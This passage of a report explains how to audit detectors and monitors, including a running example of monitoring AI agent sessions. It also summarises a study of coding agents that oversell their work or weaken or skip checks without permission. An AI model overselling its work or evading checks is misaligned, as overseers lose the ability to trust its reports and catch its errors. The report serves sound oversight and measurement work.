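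No design can avoid this much checking without extra assumptions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study how many checks it takes to show that a filter has missed few relevant items. They first generalize the result from the agent example, proving that reviews of flagged items alone can't set an upper limit on the number missed.

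They then prove that an audit must check on the order of N ÷ m unflagged items to rule out m missed ones among N, even when none were missed. This holds even if staff have already reviewed every flag and choose each item based on what they have seen so far. A simple random sample of the unflagged items comes within a constant factor of this minimum. For 95% confidence it needs about 3N ÷ m checks, so ruling out 150 missed sessions among 990,000 takes almost 20,000 checks.

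Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also warn against confusing missed relevant items as a share of the whole stream with recall, the share of relevant items that the detector finds. If 1% of all items are relevant and an audit shows that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of the stream, recall is only guaranteed to be at least 50%.

Their guarantees apply only if the company fixes the detector and the audit plan before anyone looks at the results. If staff find a missed session, the company can sensibly retrain the detector to catch others like it. But the old audit can no longer measure the new detector's recall, because the company has built the new detector to do well on it. The company needs a fresh sample to estimate the new detector's recall fairly.

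Operators cannot replace audits by counting the items their detector flags. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) explain why in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, for a classifier that blocks unsafe chatbot output. Harmful output that gets past the classifier counts as passed traffic, so the number of blocks stays the same however much of it there is.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the company gives each session its own chance of review, usually based on its score. If staff make n draws, and q is the chance that a single draw picks a given session, then:

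estimated number of bad sessions = (1/n) × sum of 1/q over the bad sessions drawn

If the company knew each session's probability of being bad, the most accurate audit would make q, the session's chance of being reviewed, proportional to the square root of that probability. A session 100 times as likely to be bad would be ten times as likely to be reviewed. In practice the company has to use the detector's score as a stand-in, and the detector gives low scores to the sessions it misses.

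Suppose 120 of the 150 missed sessions are among the 90,000 that score just below the threshold, and the other 30 among the remaining 900,000. The company uses 2,000 of its low-band reviews on the 90,000 and 1,000 on the rest. Staff will find about three bad sessions near the threshold, each with a weight of 45, and probably none among the rest. The company then estimates 135 missed sessions and a recall of 86%, which is very close to the true recall.

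However, if staff review only 1,000 of the lowest-scoring sessions and find nothing, there could still be about 2,700 bad sessions in that group, and recall could be as low as 23%. Concentrating reviews near the threshold gives a better estimate if the score is informative, but it is less likely to reveal a type of bad session that the detector doesn't recognise at all. A company worried about such sessions should keep a good part of its audit for the lowest scores, even though staff will almost always find nothing there.

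Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a combination of the two methods. They divide the items into strata and give each stratum a number of reviews in proportion to its size. Within a stratum they favour items on which the classifier seems more likely to be wrong, then average the weighted results:

estimated error rate = sum over strata of (stratum's share of all items × importance-sampling estimate within the stratum)

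Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, used six fully labeled datasets. They hid the labels, drew samples by each method hundreds of times and compared the estimates with the true error rate. The last three columns below show how many times larger the average squared error was with simple random sampling. A value of 9 means random sampling would need about nine times as many reviews to be as accurate.

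| Data (true error rate) | Reviews | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits (0.99%) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| | 1,400 | 0.99 | 7.82 | 9.27 |
| Company's private data (0.44%) | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Digits, a smaller set (3.78%) | 40 | – | 2.28 | 2.52 |
| | 80 | – | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Breast cancer (2.46%) | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
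| CIFAR10, photographs (18.83%) | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Credit default (18.88%) | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

The combined method always beat random sampling, by a factor of 1.4 to 9.3, and the gains were largest on the two datasets with the fewest errors. Its main advantage seems to be that it is safer when the scores are unreliable. On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores were a poor guide to the errors, but adding strata fixed this.

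The combined method did worse than plain importance sampling three times. The gaps on CIFAR10 and the private data are well within the uncertainty of the experiment, but the gap on the smaller set of digits, 3.44 against 2.20, is probably real. Plain importance sampling can shift reviews to the strata with the most errors, while the combined method has to allocate them by stratum size. On MNIST, the combined method also did worse than an adaptive version of importance sampling, which uses early labels to improve later draws and reached 10.3 and 12.8.

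These results are encouraging for overall error rates, but they don't carry over to recall. In the agent example, the detector makes 9,300 errors, of which 9,150 are false positives. An audit could estimate the overall error rate very accurately and still provide almost no information about the 150 misses. Allocating reviews in proportion to band size would also work poorly for the company, since the middle band would get about 30 of the 3,300 reviews. The table also shows selected settings from a larger set of experiments, and an operator without labels can't tell in advance which setting will work best.

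Another approach is to check the items that should be most informative instead of choosing them at random. *Classifier performance estimation with unbalanced, partially labeled data* (2018), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, considers an operator who, like the agent company, investigates only items that score above a threshold and can't see how many positives fall below it. The study aims to estimate recall and the derivative of precision with respect to recall, meaning how much precision the operator loses for each point of recall gained by lowering the threshold. An operator needs both to decide where to set the threshold. In the agent example, adding the middle band to the high band raises recall from 60% to 85% and cuts precision from 60% to 8.5%, a loss of about two points of precision per point of recall.

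In the Lincoln Laboratory simulations, labelling outliers gave better estimates than labelling random items, and often did as well as an adaptive method designed to pick the best item to label next. Results on real anomaly-detection data also supported the approach. But hand-picked outliers have no known probability of selection, so weighting can't correct for how they were chosen, and the estimate has to depend on a model of how scores relate to labels.

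*Evaluating multiple models* (2025) also uses a statistical model, which combines a few labelled items with many unlabelled ones and the scores of several classifiers. In tests that included healthcare and content moderation, its estimates had errors 5.1 times smaller than estimates from the labelled items alone, a larger improvement than most of the sampling designs achieved. The method would be hard to rely on for bad sessions that every classifier scores as harmless, because only the labelled items could reveal them.

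### The discard pile in legal document review

Lawyers have argued for years about how to estimate what a search has missed. In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over its relevant documents, and a large company may have millions of emails. Typically a program scores the documents, and reviewers read them from the highest score down until few are relevant. Nobody reads the rest, which lawyers call the null set or discard pile.

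An elusion test is a random audit of that pile. The elusion rate is the share of documents in the pile that are relevant, or the "error rate of the discard pile" in Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the manual for a widely used review program. Recall follows from it:

recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + elusion rate × documents in the pile)

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, gives an invented example with 5,000,000 documents. Reviewers read a million of them and mark 250,000 as relevant. In a sample of 2,000 from the other four million, 40 are relevant. This elusion rate is only 2%, but it amounts to 80,000 missed documents, so recall is 76%. Allowing for chance in the sample, recall is between 70% and 81%.

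Calculating recall from the elusion rate also requires the size of the pile and the number of relevant documents found. A pile of 990,000 documents with an elusion rate of 0.1% contains 990 relevant ones. Recall is 99% if the reviewers found 100,000 relevant documents, but 46% if they found 840. A low elusion rate is therefore weaker evidence of high recall when relevant documents are rare.

Another ACEDS article works through a case with few relevant documents. A sample of 1,078 documents from the pile contains three relevant ones, so the elusion rate is between 0.06% and 0.81%, and the pile holds between 60 and 810 relevant documents. Recall is between 83% and 99%, which implies that the reviewers had found about 4,000 relevant documents. If they had found only 400, the same sample would have given a recall range of 33% to 87%.

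Many lawyers have instead settled on a fixed sample of 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate any share to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation" on that number in the profession, and *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) remarks that people who quote this margin of error just mean a random sample of about 2,400. The margin applies to the share of relevant documents in the pile, and the margin for recall can be far wider. If the agent company read 2,399 low-scoring sessions and found no bad ones, recall could still be as low as 40%.

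Searchers who skip such tests tend to greatly overestimate how many of the relevant documents they have found. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents about a train accident on 51 topics, stopping when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack conclude that people often mistake high precision for high recall. In a later experiment they cite, most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, when the average was 7%.

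The test also has to cover the documents discarded at every stage. Lawyers often use keywords to shrink a collection before the program scores it, and a sample of the program's discards contains none of the documents that the keywords removed. In an example by Grossman and Cormack, the keywords, the program and the reviewers each catch 85% of the relevant documents that reach them, so overall recall is 61% (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

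The elusion test takes the reviewers' own decisions for granted, and in the ACEDS example their mistakes lower recall from 76% to 37%. For this reason, a US court handling lawsuits over insulin prices rejected a plan to sample only the discard pile in April 2025. It ordered a stratified sample of the documents that reviewers had accepted, rejected and never read. (The author of the ACEDS article has advised plaintiffs in that litigation.)

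### Blocked payments

A lawyer can open a discarded document at any time and see what it is, but some detectors trigger an action that destroys the evidence of whether they were right. If a payment company blocks a card payment, the cardholder never has a charge to dispute, so nobody learns whether the payment was fraudulent.

In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Manapat explains how the payment company Stripe dealt with this problem. Stripe's model scores each payment and, in his example, blocks those scoring above 50. A new model trained a year later, with the same method and the same amount of data, performs much worse. He attributes most of the drop to the first model rather than to fraudsters adapting, because the first model had been blocking the fraud that the second needed to learn from.

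The remedy is to let a small random share of the would-be blocked payments go through and wait to see which ones cardholders dispute. Manapat illustrates it with invented figures for a million payments and a 5% release:

| | Payments | Outcome known | Fraudulent among these | Weight | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50, allowed | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
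| Score above 50, normally blocked | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

Precision is 4,000 ÷ 5,000, or 80%. Recall is 80,000 ÷ 90,000, or 89%. The 1,000 legitimate payments in the release stand for 20,000, so the false-positive rate is 20,000 ÷ 910,000, or 2.2%.

Stripe can calculate recall this way because cardholders report the fraud they notice among the payments that went through. The agent company has no such reports for most of its unflagged sessions. Releasing blocked sessions would show how many of its flags are wrong, but the company would still need the expensive audit of the low band to find out what it misses.

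A flat 5% release is wasteful. When a payment has the highest possible score, Stripe can be fairly sure that it is fraud, and letting it through costs money and teaches little. Manapat recommends a release chance that falls as the score rises, from a fairly high value just above the threshold to perhaps one in 10,000 at the top. Each released payment then gets its own weight, as in this tiny example based on his:

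| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | legitimate |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | fraud |
| between 50 and 62 | 25% | 4 | legitimate |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | fraud |

At a threshold of 50, the blocked payments have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. The total weight of fraud is 6, so recall is 83%. On the same four rows, a threshold of 62 raises precision to 100% and leaves recall at 83%, while a threshold of 40 gives 60% precision and 100% recall. Stripe can test any number of new models on the same records this way, whereas a live comparison between two models tests only those two.

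Manapat reports that when Stripe tracked precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, the figures fluctuated. A payment released with a chance of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so a single such payment entering or leaving the window could shift the estimate substantially. A gentler slope in the release chances, or more data, would reduce the fluctuations.

The other problem is that payments aren't independent. A fraudster whose card is declined will often try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being released, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. Manapat's solution is to make one random decision for the whole payment session and apply it to every attempt. An agent company would need the same precaution, since a blocked agent may retry. Making the decision once per customer would be safer, because a determined customer could open a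 new session.

Stripe's *How we built it* reports that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that Stripe's fraud detector wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Out of a million payments, that is about 1,000 frauds and 999 wrongly blocked legitimate payments. Even if the detector caught every fraud, about half of its blocks would be mistakes.

### Withheld medical alerts

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) applied the same idea to hospital alerts in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*. They trained three models on Stanford patient records to predict whether blood tests for hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood), sodium and troponin (a sign of heart damage) would give abnormal results. When a model predicts either a normal or an abnormal result with high confidence, an alert advises the doctor not to order the test. If the doctor agrees,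 there is no result to compare with the prediction.

Once doctors use a model to predict test results, the tests they still order are the ones whose results are hard to predict, which makes a good model look worse. Corbin and colleagues found that the area under the ROC curve was up to 20% too low when calculated only from tests that would still have taken place. They warn that this could lead a hospital to scrap a successful system.

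Their remedy is to withhold some alerts at random, for example 5% of them, and give each of the resulting tests a weight of 20. The weighted estimates matched the models' true performance at every alert threshold they tried. Withholding a smaller share of alerts made the estimates vary more, because each test had a larger weight.

Corbin and colleagues simulated all of this on 10,000 past tests for each model and withheld no alerts from real doctors. The simulation shows that the arithmetic works, but it can't show how doctors would react to alerts that appear inconsistently. The researchers also considered using the cases in which doctors ignore an alert and order the test anyway, which would need no withholding. They rejected this because doctors probably ignore alerts for reasons that depend on the patient and aren't recorded, so nobody would know the right weights.

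### When letting cases through does too much harm

Randomly releasing flagged outputs to measure a detector deliberately allows some harm, and how much depends on which outputs the operator releases. Suppose the agent company blocks all 10,000 flagged sessions. Releasing 5% of every band at random would let through about 42 bad sessions, 30 of them from the high band, where staff already know the precision from reading the logs. Releasing 300 sessions from the middle band instead would let through about eight bad sessions and spare about 292 harmless ones from a wrongful block. Random release therefore does the least harm where the detector is usually wrong, and sometimes even does some good there.

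For card fraud, the harm is mostly financial, and the payment company can set a limit on losses in advance. Manapat imagines a risk team that deliberately lets through up to $10,000 of fraud a month, mainly by allowing payments near the threshold. For Corbin and colleagues' alerts, the harm from withholding an alert is an unnecessary blood test, which the patient would have had anyway without the system.

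The case is much weaker when a single missed item can do serious and permanent harm, especially to someone who never agreed to take part. A hospital could hardly withhold alerts about lethal drug doses at random, and the agent company should not release a session in which an agent seems to be deleting a customer's only backup. Releasing only a small share of items doesn't solve this, because it reduces the number of people harmed but not the harm to each of them.

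An operator often doesn't have to release blocked items to find out whether the detector was right. Release is necessary only when the answer depends on later events, such as whether a customer disputes a payment. If a reviewer can tell from the record what an item was, the operator can keep the block and have the reviewer read a random sample of blocked items. This works for a finished agent session, but less well when the detector stops the agent at its first suspicious step, because the log ends before the agent has clearly broken a rule. The operator could then let the agent continue in an isolated copy of the system, where it can't damage anything real, though the agent might behave differently there.

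When random checks are not possible, *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (Dervovic and Cashmore, 2025) offers a statistical substitute. The analyst fills in the missing labels many times with plausible values and calculates precision and recall each time, which gives a range of results instead of a single figure. For blocked items, the range depends on what the analyst assumes about them, and that assumption cannot be checked directly unless some of them are released.

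## When the reviewers are wrong or cannot tell

So far, we have assumed that the company's staff judge every session correctly. Real reviewers miss some bad sessions, call some harmless ones bad, and sometimes can't decide. A reviewer is in effect another detector, with its own recall and false-positive rate, and its errors carry over into every rate the company calculates from the verdicts.

### Correcting for a fallible reviewer

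Suppose the reviewers recognise 90% of bad sessions and wrongly call 1% of harmless ones bad. The share of sessions they call bad is then a mixture:

observed share = true share × reviewer's recall + (1 − true share) × reviewer's false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share − reviewer's false-positive rate) ÷ (reviewer's recall − reviewer's false-positive rate)

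*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests.

In the high band, these reviewers would call 544 of the 1,000 sessions bad: 540 of the 600 bad ones and 4 of the 400 harmless ones. The correction gives (54.4% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 60%, which is the true rate. Even without the correction, the company's estimate would be off by less than six percentage points.

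### Why small errors matter for rare events

If the same reviewers read a random sample of the whole stream, they would call 1.089% of sessions bad, almost 11 times the true rate of 0.1%. About 92% of their "bad" verdicts would be wrong, because bad sessions are so rare.

The correction can fix this only if the company knows the reviewers' false-positive rate almost exactly:

| Assumed false-positive rate of the reviewers | 0.90% | 0.95% | 1.00% (the truth) | 1.05% | 1.10% |
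|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected share of bad sessions | 0.21% | 0.16% | 0.10% | 0.04% | −0.01% |

To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.05 percentage points, the reviewers would have to read about 152,000 sessions already known to be harmless, which would take 25,000 hours. Even then, the corrected share could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16%.

The damage to the detector's measured error rates is very uneven. Here is what the company would get, on average, from the stratified audit if it didn't correct for these reviewers' mistakes:

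| | Truth | Measured with fallible reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8.5% | 8.6% |
| False-positive rate | 0.92% | 0.92% |
| Recall | 85% | 8% |

The recall estimate falls sharply because of reviewer mistakes in the low band. Reviewers call about 30 harmless sessions bad among the 3,000 they check there, and each of those mistakes counts as 330 sessions, so the audit overcounts missed bad sessions by roughly 9,900. The precision estimate hardly changes, partly because the bad sessions that reviewers clear in the flagged bands happen to nearly offset the harmless ones they call bad.

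Reviewers do less harm if their only mistake is missing bad sessions. If they overlook a tenth of the bad sessions in every band, the detector's measured recall stays at 85%, because the counts of bad sessions it caught and missed shrink by the same proportion. But reviewers probably overlook the same subtle cases as the detector. If they recognise 90% of the flagged bad sessions and only half of the unflagged ones, measured recall rises to 91%.

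In the earlier audit, staff read 3,000 low-scoring sessions and called none of them bad, so their false-positive rate on such sessions is below about 0.1%. But staff who had stopped paying attention and marked everything harmless would have produced the same result. The company can test for this by mixing sessions known to be bad into the ones staff read.

False "bad" verdicts are quick to recheck because there are so few. Rereading 30 sessions takes five hours. If a second reader has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, the combined false-positive rate falls to 0.01% and measured recall rises from 8% to 76%. In practice, a confusing session will often mislead both readers, so the improvement would be smaller.

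### How false alarms affect reviewers

A reviewer's error rates may also depend on what the detector sends. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested Axelsson's worry about frequent false alarms with 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, recruited through computing mailing lists, the university's security office and two security courses.

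The participants played junior analysts. Each alarm concerned a user who appeared to have logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between the logins, and the participant decided whether to escalate it to a senior analyst. False alarms had causes such as private networks that disguise a user's location. One group saw 25 true alarms and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false. Nobody told the participants how reliable the alarms were or whether their decisions were right.

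| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalations that were right (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Share of all decisions that were right (median) | 74% | 76% |
| Minutes taken (median) | 13.4 | 18.8 |

Most of the fall in precision from 80% to 33% comes from the lower base rate of true alarms rather than from less accurate judgment. The group averages imply that participants wrongly escalated roughly 28% of the false alarms in the first group and 23% in the second. Someone who escalated 78% of true alarms and 28% of false ones in both sets would have a precision of 74% on the first set and 31% on the second.

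The clearest effect was that people who saw more false alarms took about 40% longer to make the same number of decisions. The difference in the share of true alarms escalated was not statistically significant, but the means were 78% and 69%, and a study this small could easily have missed a real decline. The paper also cites an experiment in which people became worse at spotting phishing emails as these became rarer, with the effect appearing when 99% of the emails were harmless.

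Those results are reassuring about the agent company's high band, where 40% of the flags are false. They provide little evidence about a low-band audit, in which a reviewer might read thousands of sessions without seeing a bad one. They also suggest that a false-positive rate of 1% is optimistic for reviewers with little training, though professionals who have more than 20 seconds per case should do much better than these volunteers.

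### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read far more sessions than people can, so a company might let one do the reviewing. If it simply counts the model's verdicts, the model's errors distort the results in the same way as a person's. The usual remedy is to have people label a random subset and use their labels to correct the model's total. Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general method for this in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

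estimated share = model's share over all items + average of (human verdict − model verdict) over the labelled items

Suppose a model reads all 9,000 sessions in the middle band and calls 375 of them bad, or 4.2%. These include 200 of the 250 that really are bad. People label 300 sessions at random and find 8 bad ones, while the model calls 12 of the same 300 bad. The model's share is therefore too high by 4 ÷ 300, or 1.3 percentage points, in this sample. Subtracting 4 ÷ 300 from 375 ÷ 9,000 gives a corrected share of 2.8%, which matches the true share of 250 ÷ 9,000 to one decimal place.

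The correction works however bad the model is, as long as the labelled subset is random and the human labels are correct. A better model only makes the estimate more precise. In this example, the model narrows the margin of error by only about 4% compared with using the 300 human labels alone. If it wrongly judged 0.1% of harmless sessions to be harmful, instead of 2%, the margin would halve, as it would with four times as many human labels.

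When bad items are rare, the simple method helps only if people and the model disagree on fewer items than there are bad ones. This condition is very hard to meet in the low band, where a model that recognised 80% of the bad sessions would have to misclassify fewer than about one in 8,000 harmless ones. Later versions of the method estimate how much to rely on the model, but Choi and colleagues point out that this estimate adds its own uncertainty when there are few labels.

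The company could also use the model's verdicts to choose which sessions people read. If the model flagged 80% of the bad sessions in the low band and 1% of the harmless ones, it would flag about 10,000 sessions, including 120 of the 150 bad ones. People would then find one bad session in every 84 they read, instead of one in 6,600. They would still have to sample the unflagged sessions at random, because those include the other 30 bad ones.

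Prediction-powered inference needs new human labels for every period. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring*, by Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues at Amazon, describes a way to avoid this when tracking the share of customer visits that go to product pages with errors. At the start of each cycle, people audit a sample to measure the recall and false-positive rate of an existing classifier. For the rest of the cycle, the team runs only the classifier and uses those rates to correct its results, just as for a fallible reviewer.

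This correction assumes that the classifier's recall and false-positive rate stay the same until the next audit. Sadinle and colleagues explain that they will if defective products keep showing the same signs, and sound products do too. The assumption is riskier for AI agents, whose behaviour can change with each new version. If the reviewing model caught 90% of the old version's rule-breaking but only 60% of the new version's, the corrected figures would show bad sessions falling by about a third even if the agent broke rules just as often.

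### When a model reviewer saves human work

Choi and colleagues measured how often a model reviewer reduces the number of human labels needed to estimate how often a language model answers correctly, when people can check only some of its answers. They used two sets of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers, one of 8,000 text questions and one of 1,000 questions with images.

They first simulated audits without a model reviewer, sampling answers from groups based on the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence was often far too high, by almost 60 percentage points for one model on the image questions, but it was still useful for grouping. With 200 labels for GPT-5.5, whose true accuracy was 80.5%, the typical error of the accuracy estimate was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size and 4.6 points when they took the same number from every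 group.

They then had each of eight models judge the answers of the other seven, which made 56 pairs. They needed human labels only to measure the judge's recall and false-positive rate. Using the judge required fewer human labels than a simple random audit in 6 of the 56 pairs on the text questions and in none on the image questions. These results favor the judges, because they assume that the auditor already knows the best mix of right and wrong answers to label and can find them without any effort.

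A judge can agree with the answer key most of the time and still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking answers directly. When most answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly everything scores well without telling right answers from wrong ones. In the best pair, GPT-5.5 judged a much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, and reduced the human labels needed by about 31%.

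The same formula gives a worse result for the agent company. With a judge that correctly labels 90% of bad sessions and mislabels 1% of harmless ones, the company would need more than 12 times as many human labels as in a simple random audit. Nearly all of those labels would be needed to measure the judge's false-positive rate.

The human labels may also be wrong. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues apply the correction for a fallible reviewer to the human reviewers too. The company then has to measure its staff's error rates on a set of sessions whose labels experts have agreed on together. The uncertainty from that smaller set remains however many more sessions the staff read. If nobody knows the staff's error rates, one verdict per session isn't enough to work out the true share without further assumptions.

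Wrong human labels also distort the measurement of a model judge, because its apparent recall then reflects agreement with people rather than with the truth. Choi and colleagues show how to remove this distortion if the human error rates are known and people and the model make independent mistakes. People and the model will often both misjudge a session with a misleading log, so independence is doubtful. The appendix contains only mathematics, and their experiments treat the answer key as perfect.

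### A second check on one side only

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026), by the AI research organisation Transluce, relies on a model reviewer to estimate how often coding agents misbehave in real use. Transluce analysed 8,600 sessions from its own staff and from a public dataset. *SWE-chat* (2026) describes that dataset as almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs, and warns that these early adopters may not represent other users.

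The judge was Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model given detailed written instructions. It checked for "overselling", where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and "monitor evasion", where the agent weakens or skips a check on its work without permission. The judge labelled a case severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live.

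| | Sessions | Behaviour present | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, public dataset | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Overselling, public dataset | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Monitor evasion, Transluce's own sessions | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, Transluce's own sessions | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

Transluce especially wanted to avoid false positives among the severe cases. While refining the instructions, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, re-examine every case that the judge had called severe. The model had to argue as strongly as it could that the behaviour was absent, then decide whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions.

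This check could remove false positives, but it couldn't recover severe cases that the judge had missed or rated as mild. Invented figures show what that can do to a rate. Suppose that 150 of 5,000 sessions are truly severe, or 3.0%:

| | Truly severe cases found | False severe verdicts | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 90 | 60 | 3.0% |
| After the sceptical check | 85 | 10 | 1.9% |

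The check raises precision from 60% to 89%, but it moves the reported rate further from the truth because false positives no longer offset the misses. A one-sided check is therefore more useful for finding trustworthy examples than for estimating the rate. To improve the estimated rate, the second model would also have to examine a random sample of the sessions that the judge did not call severe. In Transluce's data, the judge found non-severe monitor evasion in 12.8% of public sessions, and these would be the most promising to check. If one in ten of them were severe, the severe rate would rise from 1.9% to 3.2%.

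Other choices in the study also lower the rate. The judge was told to treat anything unknown as not severe, and Transluce points out that a transcript without the full code often doesn't show how much a skipped test mattered. The researchers compared the judge with a small set of transcripts labelled by hand, which may have revealed some misses, but they give no estimate of its recall.

There is better evidence that false positives are rare. The judge found at most one severe case of monitor evasion among Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, so its false-positive rate there was probably below about 0.13%. That is far too low to explain the 1.9% in the public data. But the public sessions may be harder to judge, because some contain many more rules that an agent could seem to break.

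The 1.9% is also much less certain than the number of sessions suggests. If the sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.6% to 2.3%. But one user supplied 41 of the severe monitor-evasion cases, almost half of the total. Without those cases the rate would be about 1.1%, well outside that interval. (Transluce's chart of cases per user adds up to 76, while 1.9% of 4,990 sessions is about 95. On the chart's numbers, the rate without that user would be 0.7%.)

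The interval is too narrow because sessions from one user resemble each other. This user's projects had explicit rules about code review, which the agents broke repeatedly. Treating users instead of sessions as independent makes the margin of error roughly four or five times as wide, so the interval would stretch from near zero to more than 3%. A different group of volunteers could easily have produced half the rate or double it.

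### Unconfirmed gunshots

Sometimes a reviewer can't establish the truth. ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking, uses microphones across a city to detect gunfire. Software picks out suspicious sounds, and the vendor's employees listen to them and either dismiss them or alert the police, normally within a minute. Officers then search the area. If they find a victim or shell casings, the alert was probably right, but if they find nothing, the sound could have been a firework or a real shot that left no trace.

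Two city audits counted how often officers found evidence. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers documented evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome.

New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* separates alerts that officers couldn't confirm from those they judged to be wrong. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and left 771 unconfirmed. The precision depends almost entirely on how one counts the unconfirmed alerts:

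| Unconfirmed alerts counted as | Precision |
|---|---|
| false | 122 ÷ 940 = 13% |
| missing, and left out | 122 ÷ 169 = 72% |
| true | 893 ÷ 940 = 95% |

The comptroller said that 87% of alerts sent officers to "loud noises that don't turn out to be confirmed shootings", according to ASIS International's *NYPD Officers Spent Thousands of Hours Responding to Unconfirmed Gunshot Detect Alerts*. The wording is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that 87% of the alerts were false.

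The vendor's figures are very different. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, puts the system's accuracy in 2022 at 97.63% and the share of false alerts at 0.36%. Both figures depend on police departments reporting errors, so an alert counts as correct if officers find nothing and the department doesn't report a mistake.

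Edgeworth tested whether customers who rarely report errors had inflated the measured accuracy. Removing them lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the share of errors rose by more than a quarter in the most affected year of the earlier edition, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), as accuracy fell from 97.39% to 96.65%. The test compares customers only with each other, so it can't detect a failure to report that they all share. In New York, officers judged 5% of the June 2023 alerts unfounded, 14 times the vendor's share of false alerts, although early-summer fireworks may have made that month unusual. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) conclude that the vendor's methods lack "a reasonable level of scientific rigor".

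A false-positive rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of harmless bangs the microphones picked up. The audits and the vendor both divided by the number of alerts instead, so neither measured it. The audits give a lower limit on precision, since at least the confirmed alerts were right. The vendor's 0.36% is a lower limit on the share of alerts that are wrong, since customers are unlikely to report every mistake.

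The vendor, SoundThinking, replies in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that a lack of physical evidence doesn't make an alert false. Officers may arrive late or have little time to search, the shooter may pick up the casings, and witnesses may leave or refuse to talk. New York's police likewise argue that later events can confirm a shooting, though they don't track this. These objections are sound, but they don't show that the unconfirmed alerts were right. SoundThinking also argues that the alert is itself digital evidence of gunfire, but this assumes the accuracy in dispute.

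The correction for a fallible reviewer shows what the vendor's claim requires. The officers are the reviewers here. If they never confirm a false alert, their false-positive rate is zero and the formula becomes:

precision = share of alerts confirmed ÷ chance that officers find evidence of a real shooting

In New York, 13% of alerts were confirmed. If officers find evidence of half of all real shootings, precision is 26%; if they find it for a quarter, precision is 52%. Nearly every alert would be right only if officers found evidence of as few as about 13% of real shootings.

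Later data from Durham, North Carolina, allow a rough comparison between ShotSpotter and emergency calls. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation*, ShotSpotter alone produced 54% of the reports of gunfire but only 26% of the confirmed shootings. Emergency calls alone produced about 28% of the reports and 40% of the confirmed shootings. Police therefore confirmed reports that came only from callers about three times as often as reports that came only from ShotSpotter.

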